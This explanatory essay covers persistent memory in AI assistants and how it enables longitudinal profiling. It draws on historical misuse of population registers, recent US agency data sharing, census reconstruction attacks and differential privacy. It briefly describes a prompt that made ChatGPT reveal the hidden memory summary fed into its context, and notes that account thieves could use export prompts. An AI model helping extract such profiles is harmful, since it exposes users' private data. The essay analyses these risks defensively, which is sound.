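# Persistent Memory in AI Assistants and the Risk of Longitudinal Profiling

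## What AI assistants remember and how a profile builds up

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Early versions started nearly every conversation from scratch. All five now have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about a user and reuse it in later conversations. For example, if a user mentions once that they don't eat meat, the assistant can suggest vegetarian recipes from then on.

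A user's profile is everything a company stores or derives about them, including summaries and inferences the user never wrote. It grows with use, as people ask assistants about dinner, rashes, rent, difficult bosses and visas, often in the same week and in their own words. Longitudinal profiling is learning about a person by combining records from a long period, and an assistant with memory does some of it by working as intended.

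### From one conversation to the next

A language model, the component that writes the replies, consists of billions of numbers that training fixes in advance. Chatting almost never changes them. An assistant with memory is rereading notes that the surrounding software supplies, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026). The notes usually sit in searchable storage run by the operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant and its servers, including any later owner. The process goes roughly like this:

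1. The user has a conversation, and the operator stores the transcript.
2. Software picks out facts to keep. It may do this during the chat, when the user writes "remember that I don't own a car" or mentions a new deadline, or later, in a background pass over many chats.
3. The software files these facts under topics or merges them into a summary of the user, and revises them as circumstances change.
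4. When the user opens a new chat, the software places the summary, or the parts that seem relevant, in the model's context window, the text that the model processes to produce a reply. Some assistants can also search old transcripts and add passages from them.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes finding out by accident that ChatGPT was drawing on his earlier chats. He gave it a photo of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town in California, which had come up in earlier chats. Willison then used a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary it received at the start of each conversation. The summary listed his town, birdwatching, cooking and database work, with the months in which each had come up. It also included his phone model, the age of his account in weeks, the number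 of days he had been active in the past month, and a count of messages with "good" and "bad" interaction quality. Willison had written none of this as a note, and at the time he used Claude more than ChatGPT.

### Four kinds of stored data

| Kind | Example | What the user can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | "Vegetarian"; "has two cats" | The entries themselves, with controls to edit or delete them |
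| Chat history | Transcripts that software can search | The transcripts, but not always which passages shaped a reply |
| Generated summaries | A few paragraphs on the user's work, home and tastes | Often only an overview |
| Connected data | Emails, calendar entries, photos, files | The original items, but not everything the assistant inferred from them |

Summaries are the hardest of these to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated around 22 October 2026, describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that this list may also be incomplete. By contrast, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, an undated help page that mentions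 31 October 2026, says that users can read everything Claude remembers, topic by topic.

Connected data can widen a profile quickly, because a mailbox may hold years of email from before the first chat. On a help page from early 2026, Google describes Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping. Google offers "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Photos, a user must turn on face grouping, identify their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations. Such a profile also describes friends and relatives who may never have used Gemini.

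### From an editable list to a continuing summary

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and launched it that April as a list of saved entries. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of the feature's development, ChatGPT relied on strong cues to save an entry, such as an explicit request to remember a trip, and the entries became outdated. Google moved beyond a saved list before OpenAI did, announcing in February 2025 that Gemini could draw on earlier conversations (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past chats and added "dreaming", a background process that reads across conversations and curates memories without the user asking.

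Willison objected at this point because users could easily browse and prune the old list but lost that control with the new summary. In August 2025, OpenAI partly addressed the complaint by adding memory that stays within a single project.

Claude's memory reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. In June OpenAI rebuilt dreaming to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years, and cut the computing power it needs for free accounts to about a fifth. The new version revises entries over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". This keeps the assistant from suggesting Singapore takeaways to someone who has flown home, but it also means that a fact can stay in the profile as history after it stops being current. In November Google added a Memory summary to Gemini that sorts personal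 details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, as Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026).

The marketing changed along with the product. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 2024 promise that users would not have to repeat "information" with a 2025 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, about systems that "get to know you over your life".

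Users get more useful answers in return. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a generic checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the diver's camera, housing and two flash units, names a specific trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both units. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's test scores rose between the 2025 and 2026 systems from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate as time passes. The tests use questions whose right answer depends on something the user said earlier, so they measure how well memory works when users need it, but not how often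 they need it. A parent short of time or someone with a food allergy may need it every day.

### Defaults, controls and imports at the end of 2026

Memory is often on by default. Anthropic turns it on for individual Claude accounts and for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026; in older organisations, each member has to opt in. According to Google's undated announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Gemini learns from past chats by default but needs the user's agreement to connect Gmail and other apps. Microsoft (2025) enabled Copilot's memory for everyone who had the Personalization setting on, and by February 2026 its workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was saving key information automatically whenever memory was on. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) described memory drawn from one-to-one chats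 on WhatsApp and Messenger, and by about December 2025 Meta was also sharing remembered details across accounts that a user had linked. Willison treated memory as part of ChatGPT's default settings in May 2025, but OpenAI's October 2026 page lists the newer memory system as off by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces.

The companies differ more over sensitive attributes, meaning facts that could expose a person to harm, such as health, religion, sexuality or immigration status. By default, Anthropic keeps health, ethnicity, religious belief, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory. Users can switch these topics on, for instance so that meal plans account for a gluten allergy. Anthropic excludes government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status even if the user asks Claude to remember them. These exclusions apply to memory entries,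 so a chat about a visa stays in the user's history, where Claude can search it on a paid plan. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Gemini's summary can include health, as Ellis found in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026).

Deleting a remembered fact takes more work than most people expect. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries that came from it. Microsoft says the same of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where turning memory off does not erase saved entries either. To remove one fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the saved entry and the original chat, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes it less likely to bring the matter up but does not delete the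 source. Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because Gemini can still access a copy if they do only one. Meta lets users delete a detail in settings or tell Meta AI to forget it. When Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that its user had two cats, Gemini could no longer give the number but could still report that the user had changed something about cats.

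Users can also avoid creating memories by using ChatGPT's temporary chats or Claude's incognito chats. On Claude's business plans, however, the organisation's owners can still access incognito chats through data exports, and Anthropic keeps these chats for at least 30 days.

Users can now also copy their profiles from one company's assistant to another's. Google and Anthropic both supply a prompt for users to paste into a rival assistant. With Anthropic's prompt, given in the undated help page *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks the rival to list every stored memory and anything it has learned from past conversations, word for word where possible. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which may drop personal details unrelated to work. According to Google's undated page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini also accepts whole chat archives, up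 to five a day and 5 GB each, and Google uses the imported material to improve its services, including by training models. The page excludes the United Kingdom, although Google's UK announcement presented the import tools as arriving there. After an import, the old company keeps its own version of the data until the user deletes it.

### One user over a year

Mira, an invented user, is a laboratory technician at an American hospital. Her assistant keeps short entries and has no filter for sensitive topics. She never tells it her religion or her immigration status.

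| Month | What Mira asks for | Entry the assistant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| February, third week | Filling breakfasts to eat before dawn for the next month | Wants very early breakfasts until mid-March |
| April | A polite email asking to swap a shift | Prefers not to work at midday on Fridays |
| June | A packing list for three weeks with her parents in Amman | Parents live in Amman; carries a letter from her employer when flying back |
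| October | Side effects of an HIV drug that a friend has started | Asked about side effects of HIV medication |
| November | Flats within a short walk of the hospital | Moving to a named street in December |
| February, second week | The same breakfasts as last year | Wants very early breakfasts until early March |

Each request is ordinary, and Mira gets something useful from each. Together, the entries suggest that she is a Muslim who fasts during Ramadan, because her breakfasts moved with the fasting month, which starts ten or eleven days earlier each year. The November entry gives her street. The employer's letter suggests that she may be in the country on a work visa, and a single consulate appointment in a connected calendar could settle the remaining doubt.

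The profile may also contain errors that hurt Mira. Loomba and Leong describe how a memory system might record a friend's love of sponge cake as evidence that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. The same mistake with Mira's October question would record her as having HIV. She might never notice, since the error would change little about her recipes or emails.

A filter that checks entries one at a time for sensitive topics would probably catch the HIV question, but it could easily miss the breakfasts and the Friday shifts because neither mentions religion. Mira's religion can be inferred from the combination, and above all from the dates, which no single conversation contains.

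### Three possible misusers

Disclosure limitation means restricting what anyone can learn about individuals from data that an organisation holds, uses or publishes. The methods worth having depend on who is trying to learn about Mira.

The operator already has Mira's profile and the software to read it. It could misuse the profile by using it for purposes she did not agree to, perhaps after a sale, a change of management or a bad year for revenue. Some of the boundaries that protect her today are settings the operator controls. Microsoft, for example, lists personalised advertising and memory as separate privacy choices in Copilot, and OpenAI may train models on remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Pause and delete buttons also run on the operator's software, so they protect her only while the operator honours them.

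A government can demand data that it does not hold. It might ask for the profile of one named suspect, or it might require an attribute search, which returns every user with a given attribute, such as everyone in a city who appears to fast during Ramadan. Mira could appear in those results even if no one had suspected her of anything.

An attacker takes data without any right to it, either by copying the operator's database or by breaking into a single account. Once inside an account, a thief needs little skill to get the profile, because they can use the same prompts that users rely on to export their profiles when they switch assistants. Protection against one misuser can be useless against another. For example, encrypting the operator's disks protects the data from someone who steals the disks, but if the operator holds the key, it can still read Mira's profile and a court can still order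 it to hand the profile over.

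## Learning from past misuse of population registers

A population register is an official record of everyone who lives in a country, usually with a current address. Governments keep registers to collect taxes, pay benefits and run towns. Some have also used registers and censuses to find people they meant to deport, intern or kill. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten documented cases of such misuse or of attempts likely to lead to it, six of them from the Holocaust. Officials had often collected the data for an ordinary purpose, sometimes decades before. Similarly, an operator that stores user profiles to improve an AI assistant's answers cannot know who will control those profiles in twenty years.

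### The Dutch register under occupation

In the 1930s H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, promoted a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", to simplify municipal administration and improve social research. The Dutch had completed the system, which recorded religion, before Germany invaded in 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of population registration, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti.

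The occupiers also made everyone aged 15 or over carry an identity card, and Jews' cards bore a large J. The resistance forged many cards, and one group alone produced some 80,000 documents. But an official who doubted a card could compare it with the entry in the civil registry, so forgers also needed a civil servant to falsify the entry, which some were willing to do.

Of the Jews living in the Netherlands, 73% died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the register and the cards played an important part in the higher Dutch death rate. They also note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere who were living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. This is better evidence than the comparison between countries, because both groups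 lived in the same country under the same occupiers. But registration may not explain the whole difference, because the refugees had already seen what the Nazis did, and people wary enough to stay off a register may also have been quicker to hide.

Historians name other causes too. A Nazi civilian government with a strong SS presence ran the Netherlands, while the German army administered Belgium and occupied France. Germany did not occupy southern France until November 1942, and the French government grew reluctant to hand over French citizens. Dutch police and civil servants largely cooperated. The Netherlands had few places to hide and no border with a neutral state. Networks that hid people grew large only in 1943, when the deportations were well under way. Survival also varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept the register. The register probably made an already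 determined persecution faster and left fewer people able to escape.

On 27 March 1943, about eight months after the deportation trains began to run, a resistance group tried to destroy Amsterdam's population records. The sculptor Gerrit van der Veen and the painter and writer Willem Arondeus led the group, which arrived at the registry in police uniforms and told the guards it had come to search for explosives. Two medical students sedated the guards. The others emptied the drawers onto the floor, poured benzene over the papers and set off timed charges. The fire brigade, which knew of the plan, responded slowly and then drenched the building to ruin more files.

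Even so, the attack completely destroyed only 15% of the records. It probably saved many people, but the occupiers executed twelve of the participants. An office in The Hague also held duplicate identity-card records, and British aircraft bombed it a year later. If the Dutch government had deleted the religion field in 1939, it would have lost some statistics.

### Grandparents in the German census of 1939

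In Germany the police helped decide what the census would ask. At a meeting in July 1937, the Gestapo and the SD, the Nazi Party's intelligence service, discussed a comprehensive register of Jews. They demanded that the coming census include a supplementary card giving the religion of each person's four grandparents, with prison for false answers. When the census took place in May 1939, people returned the card in a sealed envelope. According to its label, only the statistical office could open it.

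The grandparents mattered because Nazi race law defined Jews by ancestry. Within Germany's borders of January 1938, the census counted 233,846 people whom the law classed as "full Jews", of whom 213,930 were Jewish by religion. A question about each person's own religion would have missed the other 20,000 or so, as well as most of the roughly 85,000 people whom the law classed as having one or two Jewish grandparents. Someone who had never practised Judaism, or whose parents had converted, could become a target because of facts about their four grandparents.

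Historians disagree about what the police did with the cards. Götz Aly argued that officials immediately copied the ancestry data into police population registers. Jutta Wietog found that until March 1941 the statistical office was processing the cards and released information only case by case. From April 1941 the cards went to local registration authorities. Wietog thought it unlikely that the authorities used them to draw up deportation lists on a large scale, and there were easier sources, such as residents' registration files and wage-tax records. In Vienna, the authorities forced the Jewish community to register Jews with their addresses.

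The promise on the envelope lasted less than two years even by Wietog's account, the more cautious of the two. The dispute also matters because protecting one store of data does little for people whose details are unprotected in another.

### Block maps and names in the United States

The US census of 1940 recorded race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several special releases on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it produced counts for each census tract, an area the size of a neighbourhood. It supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. From late February, Calvert Dedrick, one of the bureau's most senior technical staff, worked in San Francisco to help the army with what officials called the evacuation. The government removed more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, most of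 them US citizens, and interned them.

An officer with a map showing that eleven people of Japanese ancestry live on a block knows where to search, even if the map contains no names. An officer who has found nine of them also knows to keep looking. The officer can identify them by asking neighbours, reading shop signs and looking at faces. Removing names from a small-area table therefore protects people very little when anyone on the street can work out who was counted.

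In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the Census Bureau had also released named records, and the bureau denied it. They did find that its director, J. C. Capt, had been willing to ignore the confidentiality law so that defence authorities could check census information on individuals. He was willing to do this before Congress had begun to consider the Second War Powers Act, which set the confidentiality rules aside in March 1942.

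A 2007 study by Anderson and Seltzer, listed in their *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*, examined census confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act. It established that in August 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, which the act made lawful. According to the archives, the bureau provided tables, maps and expert help for the mass removal of 1942, and named records for a much smaller request the following year.

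### Ethnic registration in Rwanda

Belgian colonial administrators kept a comprehensive population register in Rwanda. Because they favoured the Tutsi, on racial grounds that had no scientific basis, they used the register in the 1930s to help fix people as "Hutu" or "Tutsi", categories that had been rather fluid until then. Identity cards carried the label. The Belgians kept the register when they switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and the Rwandan government kept it after independence in 1962.

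Rwanda's population register was still running in April 1994, when the genocide of the Tutsi began. Local offices compiled monthly population counts by ethnicity, lists of births, deaths, marriages and moves, and a yearly list of residents. They sent these records to the regional administration and the capital. Organisers of the genocide used the information to plan killings and help carry them out, although Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that researchers had not yet described the register's role in detail. Killers also relied on identity cards at roadblocks and on neighbours who knew each family.

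Rwanda's register served opposite policies in turn without being rebuilt. An assistant's profile of a user could pass from one owner to another just as easily. It could also turn a loose description into a fixed one, as the register did, if software labels a user with a religion or an illness and later systems treat the label as fact.

### Four ways to use population data

Seltzer and Anderson sort the misuse of population data into four types. The table's last column gives each type a counterpart in assistant memory, using the example of Mira, the invented hospital technician who asked for breakfasts before dawn.

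| Type of use | Historical example | Counterpart in assistant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for large areas ("macrodata") | Stalin's government used the 1937 Soviet census to evaluate policies that included forced migration | The share of a country's users who seem to fast during Ramadan |
| Small-area tables ("mesodata") | Tract counts and block maps of Japanese Americans | The number of such users on Mira's street |
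| Unprotected microdata | The Dutch registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti | Mira's profile, or a list of names from an attribute search |
| Staff and expertise | Dedrick's posting to San Francisco | An engineer who builds a tool to label users by religion |

No fixed size separates a harmless total from a dangerous small-area table. A count for a single village may be enough information to send soldiers there, while a count for a large city has little operational use until someone breaks it down by tract or block. When an attribute is rare, even a table for a whole town can expose a group with three members.

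Microdata can identify people without using names. In 1884 officials at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave the Apaches they had counted numbered brass tags, with a different shape for each tribe and a letter for each band. Men had to wear the tags at all times. An officer investigating deer poaching later walked silently along a line of men and picked out the men he wanted by reading their tags. An account number in an assistant's database also identifies a person if it can be traced to that person alone.

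The fourth type is easy to overlook because it involves no transfer of data. Seltzer and Anderson compared the motives of officials who helped, or offered to help, and found ideology, patriotism and fear less decisive than bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. Lentz and Dedrick were respected specialists who had a chance to show what their systems could do. Under German occupation, the heads of the French and Norwegian statistics offices proposed large new data collections themselves. An operator that relies on its staff to refuse bad requests should expect some of them to be interested in the engineering problems those requests present.

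### Five kinds of safeguard

Seltzer and Anderson think few safeguards are absolute, but each can make misuse more expensive or politically harder. When persecution goes ahead anyway, persecutors without good data work less efficiently, and some people escape. Most safeguards also make the data less useful for its proper purpose.

A substantive safeguard means not collecting or keeping the dangerous fact. Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the register, so no later government could find it there. One objection is that nobody can list every dangerous fact in advance, since persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers, people with advanced education or even everyone who could read. Another is that minorities may need the data. In the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters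 of detailed ethnicity questions, because programmes to redress discrimination depend on the answers.

Technical safeguards make the data less precise. A survey of a small sample of the population cannot produce a full list of any group, and a statistics office can swap answers between records or publish figures only for large areas. In 1942, the US Census Bureau had a full count and published it down to the city block. Census offices today deliberately make their published tables less accurate.

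Organisational safeguards divide control over data. For example, one sensitive survey kept its answers in one file, its respondents' identities in another, and the "bridge" file linking them in a foreign country, out of reach of domestic court orders. That protection ends if someone brings the bridge file back. Internal rules did little in 1942 because Capt was the official who would have enforced them.

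Legal safeguards work in normal times but are weakest in a crisis. Confidentiality protections for the American census failed in both world wars, and in the second, the census director was willing to break the law before Congress changed it.

Ethical safeguards are professional norms, such as the codes that many statisticians' associations have adopted. These norms did not restrain Lentz, but the Dutch civil servants who altered registry entries to match forged cards upheld them at great personal risk. Codes can also unite people when legal protections fail, but a designer cannot know in advance who will operate the system.

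### American tax and Medicaid records since 2025

Immigration enforcement in the United States is a current test of these safeguards. Its aims are far from genocide, and courts have intervened. But records have again moved from an agency that collected them for one purpose to an agency with a different purpose.

After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions. In July 2025, the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even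 if it wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the procedure in November 2025.

*IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to halt the agreement between the agencies. The court held that tax law lets the IRS disclose an address when it receives a complete request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. On 8 September, in a separate case, the same court upheld the block on the procedure the IRS actually used, which remains in place while the case proceeds. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". Taxpayers therefore keep protection against bulk searches, though ICE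 can still obtain an address by making a proper request about one person.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had weaker protection. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees it, had promised on its website not to use immigration status for enforcement. In July 2025 it agreed to give ICE staff direct access to enrollees' names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026). A group of states sued, and a judge blocked the sharing in those states in August 2025 but allowed some of it in December. Under the December order, CMS could share immigration status, contact details, dates of birth and Medicaid numbers, but only for people in the country unlawfully. The U.S. District Court for the Northern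 District of California (2025) reasoned that the core of the policy concerned data that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, was "already entitled to know".

The data may not allow such a fine distinction. KFF found no field for unlawful presence in the version of the data available to researchers. The closest category, people eligible only for emergency services, also includes some lawful immigrants. In January 2026, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many in the country legally. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the dataset to Palantir, a data analytics company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport.

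ICE was supposed to delete the file. That summer CMS sent it again by mistake, and ICE deleted the new copy. A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court that searching for "every possible variation" was technically difficult. Palantir said it had purged its copy. The copies were harder to locate than Amsterdam's records, because the resistance there knew which building held them.

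*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, published by Becker's, reports that on 3 September 2026 the judge barred ICE from obtaining the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas. He told the two sides to negotiate over the data of other people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who arrived as children and are protected from deportation. The limits cover only the 22 states that sued. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 14% of immigrant adults, and 48% of those likely to be undocumented, reported that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries.

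### How far the comparison with assistants holds

Population registers were compulsory and people could rarely opt out, whereas using an assistant is voluntary and a worried user can switch memory off. This choice mainly protects people who see the danger coming, as the refugees in the Netherlands did. Most people use assistants for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe, and memory is often on before they have thought about it. Their friends and relatives, who appear in connected mailboxes and photos, made no such choice.

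Registers also had the same fields for every entry, so a clerk could sort a city's residents by religion. Assistant memory is less uniform, since one user may mention church every week and another may never mention religion. Until recently that would have been a strong protection, because someone would have had to read each profile. Now a language model can read them all and fill in a "religion" field for each user, with some mistakes.

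Those mistakes also harm people outside the targeted group. Suppose an agency searches the profiles of a million people, of whom 2% belong to the group it wants. The model flags 80% of the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The agency receives 16,000 correct names and 9,800 wrong ones, so 38% of the people on its list aren't in the group. An unusually careful agency might check each name, but one in a hurry might treat the list as good enough, as the IRS did with its ZIP codes.

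Assistants are more dangerous than any population register in the private information they may hold. Registers held a few facts about each person, mostly ones that neighbours knew, but an assistant's profile may include a user's debts, doubts about a marriage, medical worries and plans to move, in the user's own words from conversations that seemed private. A persecutor could choose targets by what they had asked about, and an official or a thief could use a profile to put pressure on an individual user.

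The historical cases cannot be used to estimate how likely a register is to be misused, because Seltzer and Anderson chose them for having gone wrong, and many countries have kept registers for generations without mass persecution. Records can also help victims, as evidence against perpetrators and as a memorial. Researchers have put about 410,000 entries from the German supplementary cards online, with biographical details of the people in them. The cases are therefore most useful for showing which features of a record system caused harm once the people in charge had changed, and they are not an argument against keeping any memory at all.

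### Six questions for a memory design

1. **Can anyone run an attribute search?** The Dutch and Rwandan registers could produce a list of everyone in a group. A safer design gives no one, including the operator, a way to query all profiles at once.
2. **What can someone infer from the entries together?** Four grandparents' religions gave a person's legal race in 1939, much as Mira's breakfasts point to her religion.
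3. **Does the protection survive a change of heart by whoever runs the system?** The sealed envelope and CMS's website both carried promises that later officials dropped. A setting or policy that the operator can reverse alone belongs in the same category.
4. **Could published or internal totals lead someone to a front door?** The answer depends on the size of the area, the rarity of the attribute and how easily an outsider could recognise the people counted.
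5. **Can the operator delete every copy before anyone comes for it?** Copies include backups, exports and files held by contractors. An operator that cannot say where they all are will be no better placed than ICE was.
6. **How much work does misuse take for each extra person, and who would notice?** The IRS could release a thousand addresses almost as easily as one. A design that demands separate effort for each profile, and leaves a trace that an outsider can inspect, makes a mass search slow and hard to hide.

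## Learning from the census what protection costs in accuracy

The US Census Bureau's block maps of 1942 showed where Japanese Americans lived without naming any of them. Since then the bureau has tried several ways to publish detailed counts without exposing the people counted, and it has measured how much accuracy is lost with some of these methods. An AI company faces the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy whenever it counts its users by what they have told its assistant, whether it publishes the totals or only shows them to its own staff.

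### Three older methods

Aggregation, which means publishing totals instead of individual records, hides people well in a table for a city but badly in a table for a single building. Every table for a block with one resident describes that person.

Suppression means withholding numbers that seem too revealing. Suppose a block has twelve residents, nine White, two Black and one Asian. If the census office withholds only the Asian count, anyone can find it by subtracting the other two counts from twelve. The office therefore has to withhold another count, say the Black one, so that readers learn only that the two groups add up to three. But the two Black residents, if they know each other, can still work out that the third person is Asian. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, call suppression brittle for this reason. A single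 fact that the office assumed nobody knew can undo much of the suppression, and that fact may come out years after publication.

Record swapping exchanges the locations of similar households, so that a reader cannot be sure an unusual household lives where the tables show it. The Census Bureau used it in 1990, 2000 and 2010, targeting households that stood out from their neighbours. The Bureau kept the details secret because they would have helped an attacker detect the swaps, so researchers who used the data could not estimate how much error swapping had introduced.

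In 2010 the bureau swapped households, then protected individual records from the resulting file more strictly than tables. It published only a 10% sample of the records and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people, but it published tables down to single blocks with no further protection. Like most statistical offices, the bureau assumed that totals were safer than records.

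### From tables back to records

A reconstruction attack tests that assumption by working back from the published totals to the records behind them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), many of whom worked or had worked for the Census Bureau, carried one out on the whole country in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident in 2010. Three tables are enough:

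1. The table of race shows one person, who ticked only "White".
2. The table of sex and age for White residents shows a man aged 25 to 29.
3. The table of Hispanic origin shows that he is not Hispanic.

Published census tables can sometimes be combined to work out the records of individual residents, by hand for a very small block and with software, using similar reasoning, for a larger one. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, one table shows three women aged 55 to 59, another shows one White woman of that age, and a third shows two Black women of that age. Each published number gives an equation for how many residents have a given combination of characteristics, and the solutions must be non-negative whole numbers. Standard optimisation software can search for a list of people that satisfies all the equations. For this block, only one list does. It includes just one man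 aged 67 to 69, who is listed as White, so anyone who knows his name, age and address can look up his recorded race and ethnicity.

The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables the bureau had published. For inhabited areas, those 34 contain about 5 billion independent statistics on 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person. Few different lists of records can fit that many statistics. The team calculated the largest share of a block's records that could differ between any two lists fitting the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero. An attacker can make the same calculation from public data and so learn which blocks have been reconstructed exactly. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the originals.

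"Exactly right" needs two qualifications. The records give single years of age only up to 21 and use age bands after that. They also match the bureau's file after swapping, not people's original answers. The swapped file agrees with the original answers for 96% of people overall but only 74% of people in blocks with fewer than ten residents, so the man in Yankton may have lived somewhere else.

An earlier version of the attack used 32 table sets and got exact results for 83 million people. Adding two more tables of race, one covering everyone and one covering adults, raised that number by 14.3 million. Neither table looks dangerous on its own, so an office that checks each new table separately would approve both. A filter that checks memory entries one at a time would likewise approve an entry about an early breakfast in February and another about one the following year.

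### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names. To re-identify people, the team matched the records by block, sex and age to lists that included names, then assigned the race and ethnicity in each reconstructed record to the matching person. It used commercial databases bought around 2010 and, to represent a well-informed attacker, a much better list drawn from the census itself. It then checked the results against people's confidential answers.

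Across the whole population, the attack using commercial lists was right 41% of the time. Guessing that everyone belongs to the majority group on their block did better, at 46%, because most American blocks are fairly uniform.

The results were very different for people who did not belong to their block's majority. The team focused on 3.4 million of them who lived in exactly reconstructed blocks and were the only person of their sex and age band there. With the better list, the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Guessing the majority was right less than 3% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's make-up about 20% of the time.

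Of the 3.4 million people in the group, the attack produced an answer for 2.4 million and was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial lists, it was correct for 560,000. The team also used the confidential answers to identify who belonged to the group. A real attacker would have to rely on the reconstructed records, some of which swapping had moved, and might do somewhat worse.

Neighbours usually know a person's race, but the 2010 tables also covered household relationships. Abowd and colleagues point out that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. The people most exposed were those who differed from everyone around them, and they are often the people a hostile government would look for.

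### A mathematical limit on what a release reveals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released. Imagine two versions of a census file, x and x′, that are identical except for one person's record. A program M adds random noise to its results before publishing them. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

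P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

Here P is a probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter. The limit applies in both directions because x and x′ are interchangeable. When ε is 0, changing a person's record has no effect on the probabilities, so the results reveal nothing about that person and are also useless. When ε is 0.1, changing one record makes any result at most 1.1 times as likely. The limit is about 2.7 times when ε is 1 and about 22,000 times when ε is 10.

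Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is Asian rather than White. After a release with ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise that estimate to 11% at most. With ε = 1, the limit is 23%. Unlike the protection from suppression, these limits hold however much the attacker already knows.

The usual way to protect a simple count is to add Laplace noise, which makes small errors common and large errors increasingly rare. The chance of publishing a number y when the true count is c is proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|). Changing one person's record changes c by at most 1, so it changes that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The probability that the error is at least t, in either direction, is e^(−εt).

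| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the error is 3 or more | 5% | 74% |
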